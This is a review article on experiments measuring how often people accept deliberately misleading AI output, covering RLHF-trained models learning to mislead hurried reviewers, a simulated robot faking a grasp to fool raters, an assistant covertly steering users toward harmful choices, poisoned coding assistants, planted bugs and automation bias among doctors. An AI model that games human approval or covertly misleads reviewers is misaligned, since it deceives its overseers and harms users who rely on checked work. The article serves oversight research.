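# Experiments on humans reviewing deliberately misleading AI output

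## How the experiments are set up and how a reviewer is scored

Experiments on humans reviewing misleading AI output measure how often people accept wrong output as correct. A researcher shows someone an answer, a program or a piece of medical advice, already knowing whether it is correct, and records what the person does with it. In most of these experiments, someone made or chose the wrong output to look right, unlike in ordinary tests of how often AI systems make mistakes.

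Human approval is the last check on much AI work. Doctors sign messages to patients that AI drafted, programmers merge code that AI wrote, and companies use people's ratings to train large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text in reply to text). If a reviewer approves work that is wrong, it goes into use and sometimes into training.

The research grew out of two fields. The first is the psychology of advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, trace this field through decades of studies on how a decision-maker uses an adviser's recommendation. The adviser in those studies was nearly always human, and the advice was typically a number or a two-way choice. The second field is scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise systems that know things they don't.

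### The common design

In each experiment, a reviewer sees an AI output and must make a decision based on it. The experimenter knows the correct answer (the ground truth), but the reviewer does not. The reviewer usually also works under some handicap, and the choice of handicap matters a lot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave reviewers only three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges about a short story they could not read. The judges saw only the advisers' arguments and any brief quotations the advisers chose to reveal. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM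 Explanations*, relied on reviewers' lack of expertise, asking high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

A reviewer who can solve the problem alone doesn't need the AI's explanation, so the experiment would mostly measure the reviewer's own knowledge. Handicapping the reviewer, for example with a three-minute limit, reduces this problem, but the failure rate measured under that limit may not hold for reviewers with more time. The contractors who reviewed code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) took a median of about fifty minutes per example. They could also run the code and look things up, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

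To score a reviewer, an experimenter needs to know the correct answer. Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from a dataset in which several readers without a time limit had settled the answer. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all of its automatic tests, 34 on average. The tasks that cause the most worry about oversight are those that nobody can check, so an experimenter couldn't score a reviewer on them. The experiments instead use tasks that somebody can check, and give them to reviewers who can't.

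Reviewers' decisions take several forms. Wen and colleagues asked for a verdict on the output. Jones and colleagues had people answer a question, discuss it with an AI adviser for up to five minutes, and answer again. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) that gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The study examined whether the doctors' edits removed the errors before the replies went out. Some experimenters pay more for correct judgements to motivate reviewers. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and Palod and colleagues paid a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement.

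### Scoring the reviewer

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the ground truth, so both kinds of error lower it. People who have to use the approved work will also care about the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

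The papers use different names for these measures. Wen and colleagues call the false acceptance rate the "false positive rate". To keep the comparison fair, they compute it only on questions that their model got wrong both before and after the training they were studying. Palod and colleagues call it "misjudgment", and use "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reviewers in the study by McAleese and colleagues write critiques instead of giving verdicts, so the critiques are scored on whether they include a known bug and whether they contain "nitpicks" or "hallucinated bugs", which are faults that do not exist. A hallucinated bug is a false alarm, which many programmers would call a false positive, but Wen and colleagues use that term for the opposite error.

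Jones and colleagues score the adviser on "persuader success", meaning whether the adviser persuaded the participant. A success is a false acceptance only when the adviser argued for a wrong answer.

An invented example shows how the choice of measure affects how large a change in performance appears. A reviewer sees 100 outputs, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and accepts 72 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is 84%, because she correctly accepts 72 outputs and correctly rejects 12. Her false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs she accepts, is 40%, and 10% of the 80 outputs she accepts are wrong. If the wrong outputs become more convincing and she accepts 13 of them instead of 8, her accuracy falls only to 79%, but her false acceptance rate rises to 65%, and about 15% of the 85 outputs she accepts are wrong.

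| | Accepts 8 wrong outputs | Accepts 13 wrong outputs | Accepts everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 10% | 15% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, someone who accepts all 100 outputs without reading them scores 80%, which is higher than the reviewer who read them and accepted 13 wrong ones. Accuracy alone can hide the failure that matters, which is accepting wrong outputs, because most outputs are correct and a reviewer's successes on those count for most of the score.

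A similar pattern appears in real data. Palod and colleagues showed people AI answers, half of them wrong, with different kinds of explanation. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the working text it generated on the way to its answer. Others saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups were 60.4% accurate, but people who saw the reasoning trace accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, against 46.9% for people who saw arguments on both sides. The trace readers were more willing to accept answers in general, so they also accepted more of the correct ones (75.0% against 67.7%). The share of accepted answers that were wrong hardly differed between the groups (41.9% against 40.9%), so that measure would also have missed the gap. With about 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance, but the figures still show that groups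 with equal accuracy can accept wrong answers at different rates.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how many outputs were wrong to begin with. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong on purpose, because with a nearly perfect AI even a reviewer who trusted everything would score well. A figure from their experiment therefore does not apply to an office where one draft in fifty is wrong.

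Many experiments also ask reviewers how sure they are. Wen and colleagues offered five levels, from 0% to 100%, and counted only answers above 50% as acceptance, so a reviewer who answered exactly 50% was counted as rejecting the output. Their payments discouraged 50% answers, and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. Jones and colleagues used a slider and measured how far it moved after the conversation, which can show that the adviser made someone less sure even if their answer stayed the same.

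Michael and colleagues designed their scoring to get judges to report their real probabilities. A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument she asked for. She can expect the highest score by reporting how sure she actually is. Ignoring the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of about −0.88 if she reports 70%, but about −1.35 if she reports 95%, because a confident wrong answer lowers her score so much. A stated 75% from one of these judges therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a stated 75% from one of Wen and colleagues' reviewers.

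### Five kinds of wrong output

An honest mistake is an error that nobody intended. Palod and colleagues used wrong answers that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had given to some of the exam problems.

A planted error is a mistake that the experimenter or a paid contractor puts into the output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

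In experiments with assigned dishonesty, the experimenter tells an adviser, human or AI, to argue for a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues did this in a set-up they call consultancy. One adviser who has read a story defends one of two answers to a judge who has not read it, and half the time the assigned answer is false. The adviser can respond to the judge's doubts, unlike a wrong rating on a mammogram.

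A hidden aim is an instruction to secretly steer someone towards a particular choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some got a neutral assistant, and others got one with covert instructions to promote a harmful option. An assistant can steer people without saying anything false, so the researchers scored the shift in people's choices. The ground truth is less objective than in a maths problem because it depends on the researchers' view of which of four options was best.

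Output shaped by training differs from the other cases because nobody asks the model to deceive. If training rewards a model for work that people approve of, the model can get better at having wrong work approved without getting better at the task. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Some of the wrong programs in their study were hard to read and still passed every small test the reviewers wrote.

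### How training on human approval works

The training method behind that result is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model produces several outputs for the same request, and people rate them or pick the one they prefer. The developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a given output. Then they adjust the original model over many trials so that its outputs score better with the reward model. They use a reward model because training requires ratings for far more outputs than people could feasibly rate.

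OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of this setup. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two short video clips. The judging took less than an hour of a person's time, while the figure practised for about 70 hours in simulation.

The same article describes how the method can fail. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people watching approved because they could not judge depth from the video. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue. It is less obvious what equivalent cue would help someone review a five-thousand-token passage.

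Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a hurried human approves it, and what the training signal rewards. RLHF optimizes only the reward, in the hope that correctness will improve too. If confident prose misleads people, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and training will produce more of it.

Their programming experiment had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they built a cruder substitute. Reviewers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the substitute gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests, even if it had bugs those tests missed. The substitute predicted human verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. This was close to the 0.63 correlation between one human's verdicts and another's.

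Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a person who can't check the facts has to deal with a single unreliable expert. But the consultant is instructed to argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time, whereas a model trained by RLHF may be right far more often and mislead only when a false answer would win more approval than a true one.

### Aimed and unaimed errors

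In ordinary professional review, nobody designs the errors to get past the reviewer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). The doctor has to spend time fixing such a draft, and the consequences could be worse if she misses the problem. But whether the draft leaves out the patient's history doesn't depend on how likely she is to check for it, so once she has learned where drafts tend to fail, she can look there first.

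A strategic system chooses its output partly by predicting what its reviewer will notice. It would take that advantage away, because its errors would turn up wherever she had stopped looking. Most of the experiments fall between the two. Their errors have an aim, but it comes from a contractor, a written instruction or a reward signal. How much the errors adapt to the reviewer varies widely. An adviser in conversation can change tactics when the judge grows suspicious, while a bug in a program stays the same.

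## Doctors and other professionals given deliberately wrong AI advice

In the main experiments on doctors, the researchers choose the wrong advice in advance, and a qualified professional decides whether to follow it.

Researchers call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions automation bias, a term that *Augmentation or erosion?* traces to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors, in which a professional follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. A doctor makes a commission error if she diagnoses pneumonia because the software rates it as likely, and an omission error if she sends a patient a drafted reply that leaves out a necessary warning.

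Automation bias is different from being deceived. A deceiver picks the falsehood or wording that the victim is likely to fall for. The researchers misled their participants by presenting the advice as ordinary AI output, but they didn't find out which errors doctors overlook and then plant those. The nearest case is a trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant", but also as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

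### How much the wrong advice cost

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Each case included laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. Six came with an AI model's scores for the three diagnoses, and in three of these the researchers had biased the model.

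According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, one biased model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. A second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were ordinary. Nobody told the clinicians which cases had the biased scores.

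Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). These figures imply that such software would lower a hospital's overall diagnostic accuracy if it were biased in more than about one case in five.

The 11.3-point drop in accuracy may understate how far clinicians followed the biased scores, because the registered definition of accuracy counts all three diagnoses for each patient and the model was biased on only one. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly identify as not having it. In other words, when the model's scores wrongly indicated a disease, clinicians tended to diagnose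 it too.

Language models can now give doctors more detailed advice than a score from 0 to 100. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes the trial in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult written recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 got unaltered recommendations.

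Under the preregistered plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Graders didn't know which group each physician was in. Physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

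Only half of the cases in the first group had flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the sound ones, the errors lowered scores on each flawed case by about 28 points for reasoning and nearly 37 points for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was presumably larger.

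Neither trial reports a false acceptance rate. Biro and colleagues came closer in their study of 20 doctors editing AI-drafted messages. PCMED Project reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 participants (65% to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately. With so few doctors, a 95% interval around either percentage is between 35 and 40 points wide. Still, editing a draft before it goes out is closer to many doctors' daily work than scoring a written case. Some of the flaws were harmful omissions, which a doctor can't notice by checking whether each sentence is true.

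Even a doctor who reads the evidence correctly may act on wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors graded breast images on BI-RADS, a standard scale, and then chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee still picked the right category, the trainee changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. An experiment that asked only for the category would have counted that 19.4% as successes. Trainees picked the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

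### Experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the same scale to compare radiologists of differing experience, who were shown suggested mammogram ratings from a supposed AI product. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the study's journal. The intervals in the table are rough calculations from those sizes and the spread of scores within each group.

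| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Rough 95% interval for the wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 10% to 29% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 17% to 33% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 34% to 57% |

All three groups scored about 80% when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked its radiologists only while the software was working well would see almost no difference between a beginner and someone with more than 15 years of practice. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced readers scored 37 percentage points lower than they had with correct suggestions.

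These drops are far larger than the 11 points in Jabbour and colleagues' study, but the two results are not directly comparable. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no readings without advice, so part of each drop reflects the help that correct suggestions gave. The share of wrong ratings can also exceed the false acceptance rate, because a radiologist can reject a suggested category and then pick another wrong one. The false acceptance rate was therefore at most about 80% for the inexperienced group and 55% for the very experienced.

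*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, found a larger effect of experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, once with an AI tool and once without. On scans where the tool flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the tool and only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The false findings appear to be the tool's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Thirty ratings per group are also too few to show that experts are immune.

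Experience probably helps because experts form their own opinions, which they can compare with the AI's suggestion. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily led to choose a more serious category than the image warranted. A beginner who is unsure what an image shows has little reason to overrule a warning.

### Explanations

An explanation that exposes the software's bad reasoning might help novices who lack an independent opinion. Regulators have hoped so. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review a model's logic, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

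Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea by giving 226 of their 457 clinicians heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the model's score. With a biased model, the overlay could show that the score depended on something irrelevant. For patients over 80, for example, it might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia.

Clinicians who saw heatmaps did 9.1 points worse with the biased model than with no AI (4.9 to 13.2). This was 2.3 points better than clinicians without heatmaps (from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The results are therefore compatible with heatmaps recovering more than half of the loss, but not all of it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the faults in the heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice them.

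Heatmaps show where on the image the score came from, but the clinician has to work out why that part mattered and whether it should have. The participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and the researchers acknowledged that others might understand the overlays better. Specialists don't seem to gain much from them either, at least when the advice is ordinary. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions plus visual explanations. The gain from adding the explanations was not statistically significant.

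Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that giving reasons for a recommendation sometimes increases trust in wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a related concern that language models' fluent, assured text may convey more confidence than the content deserves, but it notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether the way its wrong diagnoses were written made participants trust them more, because no group got the same diagnoses in a plainer form.

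### Training and warnings

Many of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may not have known what to look for. Two thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Teaching clinicians about this bias seems an obvious remedy.

The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, and they still lost 14 points. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped, and untrained physicians might have lost more. But the result should worry hospitals that plan to rely on a course as their main safeguard, especially since 20 hours is a lot of a doctor's time.

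A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested warnings about particular cases. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived the rating from the average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

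This improvement is about half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, but that is only a rough guide to how much of the harm the warnings prevented, because the physicians and the model were different. Both groups in the later trial also received flawed recommendations, and with no group without them, the remaining loss can't be measured.

The traffic light amounts to a second opinion from other models. The researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make them too. If several models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong recommendation, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check less carefully than one who had never seen it.

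### Simulated patients and real ones

No patient could be harmed in these experiments, and no doctor risked a lawsuit. It isn't obvious whether this makes the miss rates higher or lower than they would be in real practice.

There are good reasons to think these figures are too high. People may take less care with a web survey than with a patient, and Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that their survey differs from a clinical setting. Dratsch suggested in the RSNA press release that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. His team's participants also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, from a product they had never used. Radiologists at work may be warier, since a senior radiologist consulted for *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, noted that many colleagues had had bad experiences with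 earlier computer-aided detection systems.

A doctor at work can also examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague. Some researchers have tried to recreate part of this in the laboratory. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit, with an experimenter playing the nurse, before they prescribed treatment for sepsis. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, but the physicians knew that no real patient was at risk.

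On the other hand, the physicians in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case, more time than many doctors can give to a routine message. The trial's registration lists time pressure, fatigue and financial rewards for speed among the conditions that can make automation bias worse, and a quiet experiment removes most of them. Participants also know that someone will examine their answers. The errors were common too, making up 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and half of the recommendations given to the error group in Pakistan. A doctor who sees that many errors has more chances to become suspicious than one whose software is nearly always right.

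Liability gives a doctor a reason to check the software's advice, but might also make her reluctant to overrule it, because she would have to justify that decision if she turned out to be wrong.

These experiments probably understate how often professionals miss wrong AI advice in routine, high-volume tasks, such as approving messages at the end of a shift. They probably overstate it for a serious decision about one patient, when the doctor has time and can order another test. The differences between groups are more reliable than the raw rates, because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

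The studies by Jabbour and colleagues and by Dratsch and colleagues measured how clinicians responded to wrong advice. They don't show how accurate imaging software is in 2026, because the first collected its answers between April 2022 and January 2023 and the second used a fictional AI product. Clinicians' responses may have changed as AI has become more familiar, though not necessarily for the better, because doctors who have learned that a system is usually right have more reason to accept its next answer.

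The participants in all of these experiments worked in medicine. Even the review of AI use by psychologists cites a randomized trial with physicians as evidence of automation bias. How well the results apply to lawyers or accountants depends partly on how easily they can check the advice, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, but she has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Programmers can check AI output more easily than lawyers or doctors because they can run the code.

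## Bugs and flaws planted in AI output for reviewers to find

A programmer who runs AI-written code will see a bug only if her test triggers it. In one example from the study by McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had written a one-line function that creates any number of empty lists. A contractor changed the line so that the function made one list and repeated it. If a programmer asks for three lists, the altered function still returns what look like three empty lists. The bug shows only when she adds an item to one list and it also appears in the other two.

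OpenAI paid contractors to plant bugs like this because it needed difficult errors in known locations to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques other models' code. It gave the altered code to human reviewers for comparison, so the study also measures how well experienced, paid people find errors in AI output.

### How the contractors chose their bugs

The contractors worked on Python code that ChatGPT had written in reply to real requests. Each one edited an answer to introduce a bug and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. Then they tested the bug on an AI critic. If the critic caught it in all three attempts, they were supposed to come up with a trickier one. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the researchers found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for themselves and for the critics.

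This check selected bugs that an AI could miss. Nobody screened them for how easily a person would miss them, so if anything the selection should have favoured the human reviewers in the comparison.

Other contractors from the same pool of unhurried, experienced Python programmers reviewed the code. They declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the example was broken or not in English. Contractors also scored the reviews, but never their own work. Each scorer saw a description of the planted bug and four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing which came from people and which from models. The scorer then rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique had pointed out the bug.

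### How often people missed them

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The paper shows the three catch rates in a bar chart but doesn't give the numbers. It reports that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT was trained on bugs planted in the same way, which must account for part of its lead, but ChatGPT was not and still beat the reviewers.

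McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why, and give three reasons, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments than the models. They sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library. And some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models, but they describe these contractors as representative of those who produced ChatGPT's training data.

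Short reviews come first on this list, which matters because a reviewer who stops after two comments might find more bugs if someone paid her to keep looking. If the main problem had been the difficulty of the bugs, OpenAI would have needed better programmers.

People also miss planted flaws in ordinary prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an earlier OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Each writer produced an honest summary and one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and noted what a reviewer should say about the flaw. Reviewers listed as many problems as they could find, and the writer checked whether the intended one was among them.

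The reviewers found the planted flaw only 27% of the time (standard error 5 percentage points). They had the passage in front of them and no time limit, and the passages were shorter than the one Wen and colleagues' reviewers had three minutes to check. So people miss most planted flaws even when they aren't rushed, although the instruction to read only as much of the text as they needed may have encouraged some skimming.

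A reviewer who misses the planted flaw may still reject the summary over something else, so a missed flaw does not always lead to a false acceptance. In an office, the writer would then fix what the reviewer objected to, and the planted flaw would remain in the next draft.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Researchers in Zurich and their colleagues ran two experiments to test whether developers miss security holes because they can't recognise them or because they aren't looking for them. The experiments measured how well people review code, which is also how most AI-written code gets checked. The researchers wrote the code themselves, so the results don't measure trust in AI.

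In the earlier experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021) recruited 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security to them. For 80 participants, the code was open to SQL injection, a well-known weakness in which a program puts a user's text straight into a database command. For the other 66, the program failed to check the size of a number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting what the user types, and they have much the same remedy.

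Of the 80 participants given the SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%, though the paper's text gives 18%) found the unchecked number. Participants said they recognised SQL injection because it is common and they had seen it before. Few already had a mental image of the other flaw, though it is arguably simpler.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw.

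The code also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers had added to check that participants were making an effort. About half found it. Eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability, which would have given them a reason to stop looking.

Practice seemed to help more than seniority. People who often reviewed code were more likely to find the flaw, as were people who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, by contrast, the most experienced radiologists did best. Perhaps this is because radiologists read images throughout their careers, while developers may spend little time looking for security flaws.

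The second experiment changed what reviewers knew beforehand. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of Java for registering website users. The code had two planted vulnerabilities: it could write a user's password to an error log, and it used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords. One group received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security, and some also had to work through a long or a short checklist. The long one had 22 items, including one for each planted flaw, and the short one had seven, all relevant to this code.

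| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence about security raised the share of people who found the logged password from one in 33 to nearly half. The checklists added no significant improvement, even though the short one came close to telling people the answer. A checklist can't help much if reviewers look at the right line but don't see what is wrong with it. Many who missed the outdated method said they lacked the knowledge, and one assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment.

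Participants in both experiments were volunteers who had followed a link, and most people who opened the experiments never finished them. Those who finished were probably more interested in code review than the average developer. Neither experiment included a version of the code without a vulnerability, so the experiments can't show how many false alarms the instructions caused. A reviewer who has just heard that security matters may object to harmless lines too.

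The instruction worked because the researchers knew what kind of flaw they had planted. A manager who hands out AI-written code for review doesn't know whether to ask reviewers to look for security flaws, rounding errors or mishandled empty files. She could ask for all of them, but that would amount to a general request to review the code carefully.

### Insecure suggestions during coding

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, while they wrote code. Each had three small tasks, one on encryption and two on database and network queries. One group used an assistant like ChatGPT, which writes a block of code from a description. Another used a completion tool, which suggests how to finish a line the developer has begun. The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code. A third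 group worked without any tool.

Depending on the task, 70% to 90% of developers using the ChatGPT-like assistant accepted the insecure code, and 70% to 100% ended up with a vulnerable program. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% of the programs were vulnerable. Developers using the ChatGPT-like assistant were more likely to include insecure code than either of the other groups.

With 30 people in three groups, these percentages are very rough. If 7 out of 10 developers accept a suggestion, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to about 90%. The assistant also wasn't responsible for every vulnerability. In at least one task, every developer who used it wrote a vulnerable program, but no more than 90% of them accepted its insecure suggestion.

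Oh and colleagues think that assistants encourage developers to copy and paste code without properly reviewing it. The difference between the two tools fits this explanation, since a completion tool offers a small piece that the developer has to fit into her own line, while a ChatGPT-like assistant offers something that already looks finished. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students, respondents particularly trusted completion tools, but the laboratory results suggest that they should worry more about ChatGPT-like assistants.

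These acceptance rates are closer to a false acceptance rate than the results of the code review experiments are, because the developers either used the bad code or didn't. But their job was to get a program working, not to review code, and insecure code usually works. In many companies a colleague would review the program before anyone used it, although the results for uninstructed reviewers in *Less is More* suggest that the colleague might also miss the flaw.

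### Reviewing with an AI critic

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help with this problem. If people miss errors because they write short reviews, a model that writes many comments might point out the errors they miss. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, reviewers in the assisted group opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own.

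Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT commonly left its comments as they were or deleted them, and seldom added any. On code with naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones in 60.4% of comparisons (69% interval, 58.0% to 62.8%). They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the unassisted ones in 62.8%, so by this measure the person added nothing to the critic. Assisted reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

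CriticGPT often reported bugs that did not exist, and ChatGPT did so even more often. People reviewing with CriticGPT's help deleted some of its false reports, so their reviews contained fewer of them than CriticGPT's own critiques, but still more than reviews by unassisted people. A team that adopts a critic like this should therefore expect its false acceptance rate to fall and its false alarm rate to rise.

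False alarms take time to deal with and can also make reviewers' judgements worse. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a blog post about the study, reports that contractors sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading about an invented bug. The paper includes a sample in which CriticGPT correctly identifies a security hole, then overstates two lesser issues and ends by saying that all three must be addressed. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject may need the help most, but has no easy way to tell which of the three warnings is serious.

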